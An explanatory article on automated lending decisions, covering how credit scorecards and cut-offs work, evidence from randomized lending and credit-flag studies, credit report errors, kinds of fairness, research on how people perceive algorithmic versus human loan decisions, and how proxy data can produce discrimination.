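# Automated lending decisions and fairness: what borrowers and lenders expect from credit algorithms

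## How does a lender's algorithm decide, and what is at stake?

A credit algorithm is a statistical or machine-learning model that estimates how likely an applicant is to repay a loan, or the decision rule a lender builds on that estimate. Banks, card companies and app-based lenders use these algorithms to decide who gets a loan, how much and at what price. A lending decision is automated when the algorithm approves or refuses the loan, or sets its limit or price, with little or no human involvement. Before credit bureaus and scoring existed, a loan officer read the applicant's bank statements and tax papers, perhaps sent someone to check the home address, and made a judgement. Lenders in the United States now use credit reports and scores in nearly all consumer lending decisions, according to *Bad Credit, No Problem?* (Dobbie, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2019).

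Automated lending is just as common in countries where few people have ever met a loan officer. Kenya's licensed digital lenders, which work mainly through mobile phones, had made 8.37 million loans worth 150.56 billion shillings by May 2026, according to The Star's *CBK licenses 25 more digital lenders* (2026). The average loan was about 18,000 shillings. The Central Bank of Kenya raised the number of licensed firms to 252 in July, according to its *Licensing of Digital Credit Providers* (2026). Kevin Mutiso, who chairs the lenders' association, wrote in allAfrica's *AI Already Decides Who Gets a Loan in Kenya* (2026) that lenders used models, not credit officers, to assess the 8.37 million applications.

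Borrowers, lenders, auditors and courts often look at different parts of the process when they judge whether an automated lending decision is fair.

### From application to answer

An applicant who asks an online lender for $10,000 fills in a form with their income, employment and the purpose of the loan. The lender then buys the applicant's credit file from a credit bureau, a company that collects records of debts, missed payments and bankruptcies. Some lenders add alternative data, which is information from outside the credit file, such as bank transactions or phone use. At this point, lenders usually use fixed rules to reject a few applications, such as those that show signs of fraud.

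The rest go to the model. The older kind of model is a points-based scorecard. To build one, the lender's analysts label past loans as repaid or in default (not repaid as agreed, by the lender's test). They then fit a logistic regression, a standard statistical method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no event, and convert its weights into points. A real scorecard typically has 10 to 20 items. The one below has four, and its numbers are invented.

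| Item | Points available | This applicant | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting points | 440 | | 440 |
| Late payments, past two years | none 70, one 35, more 0 | one | 35 |
| Share of card limits in use | under 30% 50, 30–80% 25, over 80% 0 | 60% | 25 |
| Age of oldest account | over 8 years 40, 2–8 years 20, under 2 years 0 | 5 years | 20 |
| Credit applications, past six months | none 20, one or two 10, more 0 | one | 10 |
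| Total | | | 530 |

The score stands for a probability. Suppose 600 points means odds of 15 to 1 that the borrower repays, and every 40 points fewer halves the odds. Then

odds of repayment = 15 × 2^((score − 600)/40)

and the probability of default is 1/(1 + odds). At 530 points the odds are about 4.5 to 1, so the applicant has roughly an 18% chance of default.

A scorecard deducts 35 points for one late payment, whatever else is in the file. A machine-learning model can instead judge each item in light of the others. In Joseph Moss's example, from International Banker's *To Improve Financial Inclusion, AI-Powered Credit Models Must Be Transparent and Contestable* (2026), the model's software can reduce a year of account activity to average income, how much the income fluctuates, regular commitments, the number of overdrafts and the money left over each month. It then compares that combination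 with the records of earlier borrowers who repaid or defaulted. A self-employed person with uneven earnings and a healthy cash reserve may score well this way, whereas a scorecard that simply deducts points for uneven earnings would give them a lower score. This matters most for "thin file" applicants, who manage their finances sensibly but have borrowed too little for a bureau to score them reliably.

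This flexibility means that nobody can read the reasons for a decision off a table. The model may also be estimating something other than whether a borrower will repay. Schoeffer, Machowski and Kuehl (2021), in *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making*, trained a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, on 70% of the 480 complete home-loan applications in a public dataset. It reached about 80% accuracy, compared with 69% for approving everybody. But the dataset recorded whether the lender had approved each loan, not whether the borrower repaid it, and the researchers note that real systems might be trained on comparable data. Such a model imitates past lending staff, including their prejudices, and cannot show whether they were right about who would repay. Training on actual repayments is better, though even then the lender has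 outcomes only for people it approved.

### The cut-off and the price

The lender next needs a cut-off, the score above which it approves. Say that a $10,000 loan earns the lender $800 if the borrower repays and costs it $6,000 if the borrower defaults. With a default probability of p, the expected profit is

800 × (1 − p) − 6,000 × p = 800 − 6,800p

which reaches zero at p = 800/6,800, or about 11.8%. Put another way, it takes seven and a half good loans to pay for one bad one. On the scorecard above, odds of 7.5 to 1 correspond to 560 points. The applicant with 530 gets a refusal.

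Among 100 applicants who each have a 13% chance of default, 87 would repay and earn the lender $69,600, while the other 13 would cost it $78,000. The lender would lose $8,400 by lending to the whole group, so it does best to refuse all 100, including the 87 who would have repaid. Near the cut-off, most refusals go to people who would have repaid. This happens even when the lender is honest and the algorithm works properly, because a default costs the lender much more than a repaid loan earns, and the lender cannot tell the 87 from the 13.

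Lenders rarely set the cut-off exactly at break-even, since they also have running costs and doubts about their own estimates. Many refer applicants with middling scores to a person. Others have staff make the final decision on every application. Karlan and Zinman (2008), in *Expanding Credit Access*, describe a South African cash lender whose scoring model screened out the weakest applicants and produced a recommendation on the rest for branch staff, who made the final decision. The lender refused half of all new applicants.

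A lender can also raise the cut-off by charging more. If it earns $1,500 on a repaid loan instead of $800, and the loss on default stays at $6,000, the break-even default rate rises to 1,500/7,500, or 20%. The applicant with an 18% chance of default now gets an offer, but on worse terms. However, higher instalments can themselves push a borrower into default, and many countries cap interest rates. Where the law permits high rates, the cut-off can be much higher. The South African lender's standard loan for new customers ran for four months at an annual rate of 200%, so someone who borrowed 1,000 rand repaid 1,470. Even if every defaulter had repaid nothing, the lender would have broken even, before its running costs, at a default rate of 32%. The actual rate among new borrowers was about 20%.

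Finally, the lender notifies the applicant. An approved applicant learns the amount, the rate and the repayment dates. A refused applicant may get a list of the main reasons. A lender with a scorecard can compile this list by finding where the applicant fell furthest short of the maximum points. In this example, the reasons would be the late payment (35 points short), then the use of card limits (25 short). A lender with a machine-learning model needs a further calculation to estimate how much each piece of data mattered, and different methods can give different lists.

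### What each side stands to lose

A lender learns when a borrower fails to repay, but not when it has rejected someone who would have repaid. Its staff have the same lopsided view, especially if their pay depends on how their loans perform. Managers at the South African lender suspected that their branches were too strict for this sort of reason, so they agreed to an experiment.

Either mistake can also hurt applicants. Someone wrongly refused may be unable to repair their car and then lose their job, or may turn to a moneylender. Someone wrongly approved is left with a debt they cannot pay. These harms are hard to measure by simply comparing borrowers with refused applicants, because the two groups already differed in ways that led to the refusals. Researchers need cases in which credit was granted almost at random.

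Karlan and Zinman created such a case in late 2004. Loan officers at eight of the lender's branches assessed about 3,000 first-time applicants as usual and approved 1,405. They then sorted the applicants they had refused into hopeless cases and marginal ones, of which there were 787. For 325 of the marginal applicants, chosen at random with better odds for higher credit scores, the officer's computer displayed a message to approve the loan after all. Officers did not always follow the message, and 53% of the 325 got a loan, compared with 2% of the 462 marginal applicants who were not selected.

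Six to twelve months later, surveyors who knew nothing about the experiment interviewed 626 of the households. Applicants the computer had picked were 11 percentage points more likely to have a job, and their households were 5.8 points less likely to report hunger in the previous month. Their incomes were also higher, by about 16% of the median, though this result narrowly misses statistical significance at the usual 5% level. These figures compare everyone the computer picked with everyone it did not. Since only about half of the picked applicants received loans, Karlan and Zinman estimate that getting a loan had about twice the effect.

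These are big effects for a median loan of $127, and the employment figure in particular needs some caution. When surveyors asked about job histories, the picked applicants were only 2.8 percentage points less likely to have left a job, although the margins of error of the two estimates overlap. A combined index of depression and stress worsened by 0.15 standard deviations, but this is based on answers from about half the households, because a software fault skipped the questions for many of the rest. Still, the average effect across all outcomes was positive, and the researchers could rule out substantial harm on average. They also saw no signs of a debt trap. Two years later, the picked applicants were more likely to have a credit score, and their scores were no lower than other people's.

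The lender also benefited. Borrowers repaid 71.5% of the marginal loans in full, compared with 76.4% of the ordinary ones, and Karlan and Zinman estimate that the lender made a profit of about 201 rand ($32) on each marginal loan. They call the exact sum speculative, but if it is roughly right, the branches had been turning away profitable customers, which helped neither the lender nor the applicants.

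These results don't necessarily hold for every loan. Karlan and Zinman (2010), *Expanding Microenterprise Credit Access*, reports an experiment in which the same economists randomised approvals through credit scoring for small-business owners in Manila. The evidence did not support the usual case for microcredit, that access to it raises profits, business size and household spending.

For richer countries, the best evidence comes from changes to credit files. When Americans go bankrupt, the credit bureaus flag their files. The bureaus remove the flag after seven years for people who filed under Chapter 13, which involves a plan to repay part of the debt. They remove it after ten years for people who filed under Chapter 7, who give up assets and have most of their debts cancelled. Dobbie and colleagues therefore compared the two groups around the seven-year mark, when only the Chapter 13 group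 lost its flag. Before then, the two groups had followed nearly identical paths.

Credit scores rose by an average of 9 points, from 594, in the quarter the flag disappeared. Three years later, card limits were $1,328 higher, from a starting average of $2,784, and card balances were $781 higher. The share of people with a mortgage rose by 2.0 percentage points within a year, from 41.0%, but this effect occurred only in 2008 to 2011, when mortgage lenders had become strict. A related paper, Dobbie, Keys and Mahoney (2017), *Credit Market Consequences of Credit Flag Removals*, covers 246,000 people, includes flags for debts that a lender had written off, and shows the same pattern for scores, card limits and balances. A single entry in a credit file therefore makes a real difference to how much people can borrow.

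It made almost no difference to their working lives. With tax records on 3.5 million people, Dobbie and colleagues could rule out a rise in employment of more than 0.4 percentage points. This seems to conflict with the South African result, but the people in the two studies were in very different positions. Most of the Americans did not need a loan to get to work the next week, and many already had a credit card and a mortgage. Dobbie and colleagues also discuss a Swedish study of people who had defaulted on pawnshop loans, in which Bos, Breza and Liberman (2018) found that deleting the default record earlier raised employment by about 3 percentage points and earnings by about 7% over the following year. Default is much rarer in Sweden, so employers there may read far more into a default record, a plausible explanation that Dobbie and colleagues did not test directly.

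Their results also bear on fairness to lenders, because the deleted bankruptcy flag was accurate and helped predict missed payments. Among people with the same earlier score, those with a recently deleted flag were 5.2 percentage points more likely to fall behind on a credit card over the next three years, against a rate of 19.3% for people who had never filed for bankruptcy. For mortgages, the gap was 11.1 points, against a rate of 11.7%. Deleting the flag gave people who had gone bankrupt a fresh start, and lenders bore some of the cost without knowing it.

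Averages can hide the harm from loans that should never have been approved. More than a quarter of the marginal loans in South Africa were not repaid in full, and the lender's methods with defaulters included calls from collection agents, court summonses and deductions from wages. The survey results do not show how those borrowers fared. In Kenya, according to Mutiso, lenders had millions of people blacklisted at the credit bureaus over mobile loans before the industry had proper rules, many of them for less than 500 shillings. He speaks for the lenders, who have little reason to exaggerate this. People who escape unpayable debt provide indirect evidence of the harm it does. Dobbie and Song (2015), summarised in the flag study, found that Americans who won Chapter 13 protection from their creditors were 6.8 percentage points more likely to be employed over the next five years, and earned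 25.1% more. The flag had only a tiny effect on jobs, which suggests that the debt itself did far more damage than the bad credit record.

### Errors in the credit file

Even a model that works as designed can misjudge an applicant if the file includes someone else's records. Suppose the late payment on the applicant's file belongs to somebody with a similar name. Without it, the score would be 565 instead of 530, the estimated chance of default would be 11% instead of 18%, and the lender would approve the loan at the ordinary price.

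The most informative American figures on credit report errors are old. In 2012 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had a nationally representative sample of consumers check their reports from the three national bureaus, dispute any errors and compare their scores before and after. One in five got at least one report changed. Scores changed for 13%, and 5% had errors serious enough that they might have affected whether they could get credit or on what terms. A consumer advocate was still citing the 5% figure to a committee of Congress in 2021 (Ejaz, 2021, *Witness Statement of Syed Ejaz*).

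More recent surveys give higher numbers, partly because people who suspect a problem are presumably more likely to check their reports. Consumer Reports' press release *Almost half of participants in Credit Checkup study find errors* describes a February 2024 campaign in which more than 4,000 Americans volunteered to check their files. Of those who managed to get their report, 44% said it contained a mistake and 27% said the mistake concerned an account or a debt. The other errors were things like a wrong address. In Britain, Which?'s *Credit reports mistakes widespread* describes a July 2024 survey of 4,193 people, in which 32% of those who had checked their report in the past five years reported mistakes. Only a quarter of the public had checked. Neither survey used a dispute process to confirm the errors. For lending decisions, the FTC's 5% remains the better guide, though bureaus and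 their data have changed a good deal since.

Complaints are an even poorer guide, because their number can rise without any rise in errors. According to its *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026), the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau received about 5.8 million complaints about credit and other consumer reports in 2025. Incorrect information was the most common subject. The report lists several reasons for the rapid growth in complaints: more credit-repair firms and social-media advisers now use the complaint process, AI agents add to the volume, and one person can complain about up to four companies in a single session.

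The CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025) shows that by mid-2025 each of the three big credit bureaus was taking more than 50 days on average to answer a complaint. A correction that takes two months is of little use to someone who needs $10,000 this month. In a separate analysis of the federal data, ProPublica found that two of the bureaus, TransUnion and Experian, had sharply cut the share of complaints they settled in the customer's favour. By October 2025, TransUnion was granting relief about half as often as it had before that summer.

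### Four kinds of fairness

Suppose the applicant with 530 points thinks the refusal is unfair. Researchers commonly distinguish four things she could mean by that, using a scheme that grew out of studies of how employees judge their employers.

Distributive fairness concerns the outcome, meaning who gets credit and on what terms. The applicant might complain that a neighbour with the same income and debts got the loan. Procedural fairness requires a process that is consistent, accurate and free of bias, and that lets people be heard or correct errors. A lender that scores her on a stranger's late payment and gives her no way to correct the mistake is procedurally unfair, even if she would have been refused anyway. Informational fairness requires an adequate account of the process and its result. A lender gives a poor account if its letter tells her only that she "did not meet our criteria".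 Interpersonal fairness means respectful treatment, so a branch manager can violate it by being rude to her even if he approves the loan.

People seem to distinguish between at least some of these kinds of fairness. Schoeffer and colleagues showed 58 online participants an automated refusal of a home loan and had them rate it on several scales. Ratings of procedural and informational fairness had a correlation of 0.47, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. People who rated one higher therefore tended to rate the other higher, but someone can think the process is sound and the explanation of it is bad. The researchers warn against relying on numbers from such a small pilot.

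Those ratings are of perceived fairness, which is how fair people say a decision or process is. Measured fairness is the result of an auditor's statistical test of the decisions, such as a comparison of approval rates between men and women. There are several such tests, and they can disagree. A lender's decisions can have either kind of fairness without the other. In the pilot by Schoeffer and colleagues, most participants chose gender as the least appropriate data for the model to use, yet gender ranked last of the eleven items in its influence on the model's predictions. Dropping it might well have reassured people while changing very few decisions. Applicants can also be content with a lender whose approvals, taken together, disadvantage a group, and no single applicant can see such a pattern from her own decision letter.

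Trust needs a similar distinction. Trustworthiness is a quality of the decision maker, roughly its reliability and honesty. Perceived trustworthiness is how reliable and honest people judge it to be, which is what Schoeffer and colleagues asked about. Trust is the willingness to depend on the decision maker, for example by handing over bank records and accepting the result. Someone with no other way to pay the rent may apply to a lender she thinks is thoroughly dishonest, so a rising number of applications is weak evidence that customers think well of a lender. People can also rate a friendly app as highly trustworthy when it relies on files full of errors.

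Schoeffer and colleagues describe lending as an encounter between a provider and a customer. The applicant comes to the lender by choice, wants one thing and can in principle go elsewhere after a refusal, which is harder for a worker whose shifts and pay depend on an employer's software. How much this option helps depends on the market. In South Africa, refused applicants could try any other lender, but the applicants the computer had picked still ended up with 28% more loans.

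## Do people find an algorithm's loan decision less fair than a loan officer's?

Most borrowers tell pollsters that they want a person to have the final say on a loan. They may think that algorithms make worse decisions, or they may dislike having an algorithm judge them, however good its decisions are. Researchers call this dislike "algorithm aversion", meaning that people prefer a human's judgement to an algorithm's even when the algorithm does just as well or better.

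To isolate the effect of the decision maker, researchers keep the decision identical and change only who is said to have made it. Half the participants read that a credit analyst assessed the applicant, and the other half read that a computer did. If participants are assigned at random, any systematic difference in their ratings comes from this change. Few experiments of this kind deal with loans. In *Trust, Automation Bias and Aversion*, Gsenger and Strle (2021) reviewed the research on attitudes to algorithms and described it as scarce for credit scoring.

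Existing experiments have produced conflicting results. In one, people rated the algorithm as less fair than the human, while in another they rated it as fairer by about the same margin. This evidence suggests that people judge an algorithm harshly in some circumstances, especially after they have seen it make a mistake, but it doesn't support a general aversion to algorithms in lending.

### When people can see the mistakes

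The best evidence that people find an algorithm's loan decisions less fair comes from Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023), in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*. They recruited experienced American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and 179 completed the experiment. Each participant saw ten loan applicants, five men and five women, with details such as loan size, employment and credit history. Either a "credit analyst" or a "statistical model" had estimated each applicant's chance of repaying. Participants guessed whether the estimate was right and then learned whether the applicant had repaid. They then rated the estimate on five-point scales for fairness and clarity, and said whether they would trust the assessor to decide on real loans.

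The assessor got four of the ten applicants wrong, each time by predicting that someone who repaid would default. For about half the participants, the assessor misjudged two men and two women. For the rest, it misjudged all four of the women who had repaid and assessed every man accurately. The fifth woman had defaulted, as predicted, so these participants never saw a woman predicted to repay. The applicants came from a dataset of real German borrowers, but the researchers had assigned their sex at random, so the women were no worse at repaying than the men.

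By the end, people who had seen the model rated it lower on every question than the others rated the analyst. The table gives these gaps in standard deviations, a measure of how much individual ratings vary. The last column shows how much more the model's ratings fell than the analyst's after the first error, in the version where all the errors affected women.

| What participants rated | Model's shortfall after all ten applicants | Model's extra drop after the first error, biased version |
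|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.27 | 0.71 |
| Fairness | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| How understandable it was | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| Suitability for real loans | 0.53 | 0.46 |

A fairness gap of 0.33 is modest. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve and we pick one person at random from each group, the person who saw the analyst would give the higher fairness rating about 59% of the time.

Participants rated the model and the analyst about equally until the first error, after which ratings of both fell, the model's further. Mok and colleagues connect this with work outside lending by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), who found that people avoid algorithms after seeing them err. Participants who simply disliked algorithms would presumably have rated the model lower from the start. But they had typically rated only about two applicants before the first error, so a small early gap may not have shown up.

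When the errors were spread evenly between men and women, the model's extra drop was not statistically significant. But the estimates still ranged from 0.11 to 0.35 standard deviations, and an experiment with about 45 people in each of its four groups could easily miss effects of that size. It is also unclear how far people were reacting to bias at that point, because one wrongly assessed woman isn't enough to show a pattern.

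After all ten applicants the bias formed a pattern, but people still rated the biased analyst about as well as the unbiased model. Two participants who had watched the analyst give every woman a poor assessment called the analyst fair in their comments, while a participant who had seen the model do the same called it "pretty sexist". Among the comments the researchers could classify, 24% of those about the model complained of unfairness, compared with 9% of those about the analyst, though these were only eight and four comments. Praise was more common for the analyst (25% against 6%), but so were complaints about accuracy (32% against 24%). Mok and colleagues speculate that people expect some bias from a human and hold machines to a higher standard.

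By chance, 57% of the people who saw the model were women, compared with 35% of those who saw the analyst. This probably doesn't explain the results, since men and women gave similar answers.

The results are harder to apply to real lending, where nobody sees whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Even if people turn against an algorithm when they see it fail, most applicants will never see such a failure. They might notice an error in their credit file or read a news story about a biased lender, but the experiment tested neither.

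### When a refusal comes with reasons

Schoeffer, Machowski and Kuehl, in *Perceptions of Fairness and Trustworthiness Based on Explanations* (2022), expected people to prefer a human decision maker but found that they preferred an automated one. The study was larger than their pilot on automated refusals, which had no human comparison. They analysed answers from 196 people, with an average age of 26, recruited through Prolific, a website for research participants. Each person read about two applicants whom a lender had refused a home loan. Half the participants read that an automated system had made the decisions, and half that a human had.

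Everyone got the same detailed explanation. It listed the eleven items the lender had considered, ranked by importance, with the applicant's details. It also listed three changes that would each have led to approval, such as a co-applicant's income of at least $800 a month.

On a five-point scale of informational fairness, the automated refusals scored 3.68 and the human ones 3.47. If the label made no difference, a gap this large would occur less than 2% of the time. The difference is about a third of a standard deviation, roughly as large as the fairness gap that Mok and colleagues found in the opposite direction. Ratings of trustworthiness did not differ significantly.

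The researchers also split participants by AI literacy, which is how well people can understand, use and judge AI. The more literate half rated the automated system higher on fairness and trustworthiness. The other half's ratings did not differ significantly. This is weak evidence that familiarity with AI may matter, because the researchers tested each half separately, and one result can be significant and the other not even when the two halves barely differ.

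These findings conflict less with those of Mok and colleagues than they seem to. Mok's participants rated whether an assessment was fair, while Schoeffer's rated whether the lender had adequately explained its decision, and a lender can explain an unfair decision well. Schoeffer's participants also never learned whether the refused applicants would have repaid, so they didn't see the algorithm make a mistake.

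The form of the explanation may also have favored the computer. An exact income threshold and a ranked list of eleven factors sound natural coming from software, but a loan officer would be more likely to say that the household's income was a bit low for the size of the loan. Some participants may have rated the loan officer lower for sounding like a machine. Based on the written comments, the researchers think it more likely that people liked the computer's apparent lack of emotion and subjectivity.

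### Approval or refusal

Both experiments focused on bad news about somebody else. *Thumbs Up or Down* (Yalcin, Lim and colleagues, 2022) reports ten studies of how people react when an algorithm or a human accepts or rejects them personally. Contrary to managers' predictions, people reacted less positively to an acceptance when it came from an algorithm, and the difference was smaller for rejections.

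The researchers' university, Rotterdam School of Management, says the studies included loan and membership applications, and that participants rated the company after hearing the outcome. It attributes the results to people finding it easier to take credit for an acceptance when a human made the decision. A borrower approved by a loan officer can think the officer recognised her as reliable, but if an app approves her, she can credit only her data. People would rather not take a rejection personally, so it matters less to them who made it.

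People may be more satisfied with a personal loan refusal when it comes from a machine. *Artificial intelligence (AI) in FinTech decisions* (2023) reports two experiments with a total of 503 customers of fintech firms, which provide financial services mainly through apps and websites. People were more satisfied with a refusal from an AI than with one from a credit analyst. The paper's explanation is "role congruity", meaning that the AI seemed to suit the job. The result depended on the type of credit, so it may not apply to a mortgage, for example. People who still visit a branch might also react differently, because fintech customers have already chosen to deal with a screen.

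*For Me or Against Me?* covers AI decisions in general and similarly argues that people's sense of fairness depends partly on whether the outcome favours them. Some earlier studies found that people consider AI fairer than humans, and others found the reverse.

These studies help explain why people don't always consider a refusal by an algorithm less fair than one by a loan officer. But a borrower can be satisfied with a lender, or think well of it, without considering its decision fair. She may just be relieved that she didn't have to hear the refusal face to face.

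### Equal rules or room for circumstances

People who defend automated decisions tend to say that everybody faces the same rules, which is an argument about consistency, one part of procedural fairness. One participant in the study by Schoeffer and colleagues called an automated system "fair by design", and another liked that it left no room for subjectivity. A loan officer might do a favour for a friend's cousin, but a scorecard gives two people with identical files the same score.

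Others object that such a system ignores circumstances. Suppose the applicant with 530 points missed her payment because she was in hospital. A loan officer could ask about the missed payment and decide to disregard it, but the scorecard would still deduct 35 points. The title of *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018), a study of how people judge the justice of algorithmic decisions, sums up this complaint. One of Schoeffer's participants hoped bots would never have to make crucial decisions about their life. Gsenger and Strle add that customers can hardly object to a score once an algorithm has calculated it.

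Both sides agree that a loan officer has discretion and an algorithm doesn't, but they disagree about whether discretion is good. An officer can use it to excuse a payment that a borrower missed while in hospital, but he can also excuse only the borrowers he likes. A borrower who gets on well with her bank will probably value discretion more than one who suspects the bank looks down on people like her.

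Both arguments rest partly on an idealised view of how lenders make decisions. Several of Schoeffer's participants thought the automated system was fair because it looked only at numbers, but a model that imitates past loan officers applies their prejudices just as consistently. Another participant saw part of this problem and pointed out that somebody had decided to program the machine that way. Loan officers may not have much discretion either if they have to follow a score and meet sales targets.

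People also object to some of the information used in loan decisions, whether a computer or a loan officer makes them. In both versions of Schoeffer's experiment, participants complained about the use of education, gender or marital status.

### What the surveys of 2026 asked

Surveys seem to show much stronger opposition than the experiments do. In PwC's *Consumer Lending Radar Survey 2026* (2026), 74% of respondents were concerned about AI making lending decisions. The accounting and consulting firm surveyed 4,100 Americans in February and March 2026, all of whom had taken out a home loan, car loan or car lease in the past five years, or planned to.

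This figure comes from a narrower question, in which PwC asked how concerned people were that AI might use inaccurate or incomplete data in a lending decision. It asked only people who had used an AI chatbot, tool or voice assistant for a financial matter in the past year. About 45% of the whole sample had used generative AI in this way. The worry is reasonable because many credit files contain errors. But a loan officer reads the same credit file, and PwC did not ask whether people would worry less if a human used it.

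PwC's other questions are more useful for comparing people with algorithms, but the answers vary a lot with the wording.

| What PwC asked about | Share |
|---|---|
| Prefer a person to handle final approval and closing, or take part in it | 75% |
| Comfortable handling loan approval with AI instead of a person | 19% |
| Comfortable using AI tools for approval of a home loan | 37% |
| Comfortable using AI tools for approval of a car loan | 49% |
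| Think AI should lead all tasks, with humans optional | 3% |

About twice as many people were comfortable with AI at the approval stage when the question did not describe it as a replacement for a person. Many borrowers may be happy for an algorithm to do most of the work as long as a person checks it. People were also more comfortable with AI for car loans, which PwC attributes to smaller sums, simpler checks and shorter terms. PwC, which advises lenders, treats the present reluctance as something lenders can overcome with more openness and better-designed AI. That may be right, but PwC also notes that the wish for human involvement has hardly changed in more than ten years of these surveys.

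Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), commissioned the polling company Yonder to survey 5,026 people online in April 2026 for a review of AI's long-term effects on consumer finance. The FCA's *AI Consumer Research* lists twelve possible worries about greater use of AI tools in financial services, and counts people as highly concerned if they chose 5, 6 or 7 on a seven-point scale. Misuse of personal data was the most common high concern (68%), followed by having no protection if something goes wrong (67%). Bias and unfair treatment based on people's background was the least common (42%).

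British borrowers may mind biased lending more than this result suggests. The 42% is still a lot of people, and the question covered everything from budgeting apps to investment advice without referring to a lender's decision. People who have never met with discrimination may also not expect it from an algorithm, whereas anybody can lose money through a data leak.

Some other answers reflect the disagreement about discretion. Of the full sample, 59% were highly concerned that AI would keep them from discussing their financial needs with a real person. But 31% of those who already used AI saw not having to discuss financial difficulties with another person as a benefit.

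When researchers described AI tools that would review people's finances and make recommendations, 57% of ethnic minority respondents said they would probably or definitely use one, compared with 32% of white respondents. This could be because people who expect worse treatment from humans are more willing to try a machine. But age could also explain some of the gap, since younger people were much more willing to use the tools and Britain's ethnic minority population is younger on average. The tools would also work for the customer rather than the lender, so the result may not apply to loan decisions.

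By contrast, Consumer Reports' *AI in Financial Services 2025 Report* (2026) found that 75% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI in financial services could lead to bias or unfair treatment. Much of the gap between 75% and 42% may come from how each survey counted. The American figure includes people who were only "somewhat" concerned, and just 31% were "very" concerned. When asked whether AI would reduce discrimination, increase it or make no difference, the largest group, 39%, said they weren't sure. So people can worry about biased AI without having decided that it is worse than the humans it would replace.

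Surveys like these measure general attitudes, and people may answer with chatbots, scams or recent news stories in mind. Judgements of specific cases vary much more. In *Humans versus machines* (2022), people read short descriptions of computer-supported decisions and rated how fair each decision was on a four-point scale. They were somewhat sceptical on average, but their ratings depended heavily on the details of each case.

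### When people's own money is at stake

None of the loan experiments described so far affected the participants' own borrowing. Mok's participants could gain at most a $1.50 bonus for guessing well. Someone who calls an automated refusal fair in a questionnaire might think differently after losing a house because of one.

The closest evidence from real customers concerns investments. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025), customers of a large European savings bank received investment advice either from an AI alone or from an AI together with a human adviser. Customers followed the joint advice more closely, mainly because the human involvement gave it more emotional appeal, not because they thought it was better. This looks like a real preference for having a person involved. However, customers can ignore advice but not a loan refusal, and the study had no group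 advised by a human alone.

Business Report's *How providing a human touch online can pay dividends* describes an experiment with real loan applicants. Approved applicants were far more likely to accept their loans if the lender's messages included a way to reach a person than if they got updates without contact details or no updates at all. The lender had already approved all of them, so the result shows that borrowers like to have someone they can call, but not who they think should make the decision.

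Outside lending, people do not always prefer humans to algorithms. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, asked people to evaluate answers to economic questions and varied what they knew about whether a human or an algorithm had written them. Participants did not systematically favour the human answers. Evaluating such answers is much less personal than getting a loan decision, so the result is mainly evidence against the idea that people mark down anything a machine produces.

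How fair people find an algorithm's loan decision may depend as much on the information it uses as on the fact that an algorithm made it. In a Behavioural Insights Team study, participants could take money away from banks that used algorithms to decide on loans. They took about twice as much if the algorithm used information that could reveal an applicant's sex or ethnicity.

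## Which information do people think a lender may use?

A lender can truthfully say that its algorithm does not use sex or ethnicity, and still treat men and women, or black and white applicants, very differently. This happens because of proxies, which are permitted pieces of data, such as a postcode, that carry information about a protected trait such as ethnicity. People object to proxies when researchers point them out, but they don't always think the lender should have to stop using them.

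### How a proxy works

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan, 500 from each of two ethnic groups. Each scores 550 points, and the cut-off is 560. The lender has deleted ethnicity from its records, but its analysts notice that past borrowers in the east of the city defaulted less often than those in the west, so they add 20 points for an eastern postcode.

| | Live in the east: 570 points, approved | Live in the west: 550 points, refused | Approval rate |
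|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 400 | 100 | 80% |
| Second group | 100 | 400 | 20% |

The two groups had identical scores until the lender added the postcode. The resulting difference could arise without anyone at the lender knowing or caring about anyone's ethnicity.

Weaker clues can have a similar effect when combined. If an applicant's occupation, shopping habits and type of phone each predict the applicant's sex correctly 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority of the three is right 78% of the time. If men and women repaid at different rates in the past, a machine-learning model can learn to use such a combination without anyone intending it.

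Auditors infer applicants' ethnicity from other data when a lender has no record of it. For the audit in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), a fintech platform estimated each applicant's race from their surname and address, and their sex from their first name. *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring* (2026) calls removing protected traits from the data a "performative gesture", because the remaining data reveal them.

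Lenders can't remove every proxy for a protected trait, because they would have little information left for assessing applicants. Income, for example, often differs between men and women and between ethnic groups, but it also affects whether someone can afford the instalments. People therefore have to decide which proxies they are willing to accept, and why.

### An experiment with two banks

The Behavioural Insights Team's *Fairness perceptions of algorithms and proxy information* describes an experiment that tested this with real money. The team ran it in August and September 2019 for the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which advised the British government.

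Some participants played bankers and chose between two strategies. Bank A judged loan applications on financial information such as salary, employment and debts, and paid its banker £5. Bank B used "advanced computing techniques" and a broader range of personal information, and paid £6.50. Another 1,828 people acted as spectators. Each considered a pair of bankers who had chosen differently, and could move money from either banker to the other at no cost to themselves. The researchers carried out one in five of the spectators' decisions.

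A quarter of the spectators read only this neutral description of Bank B. The others also read one of three warnings. One said that Bank B used information that may be linked to sex, such as salary and occupation, and so might offer men and women different levels of credit. Another said the same about ethnicity and added postcode to the examples. The third said that Bank B used social-media data and might treat people with a large online presence differently from those with a small one.

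Moving 75p would leave both bankers with £5.75, so a spectator who cared only about equal pay would move exactly that much. Moving more left Bank B's banker with less than the other banker, which the team interpreted as punishment.

| Description of Bank B | Average moved to Bank A's banker | Spectators who moved more than 75p | Average if Bank B were more accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28p | 17.5% | −4p |
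| Warning about sex | 62p | 31.8% | 44p |
| Warning about ethnicity | 63p | 33.5% | 46p |
| Warning about social media | 76p | 33.8% | 49p |

All three warnings clearly increased the transfers, but the differences between the warnings could easily be due to chance. Most spectators did not punish Bank B even after a warning, and 22% of those who read one gave extra money to its banker, who already had more. After the warning about sex, the average transfer still left Bank B's banker slightly better off, with £5.88 against £5.62.

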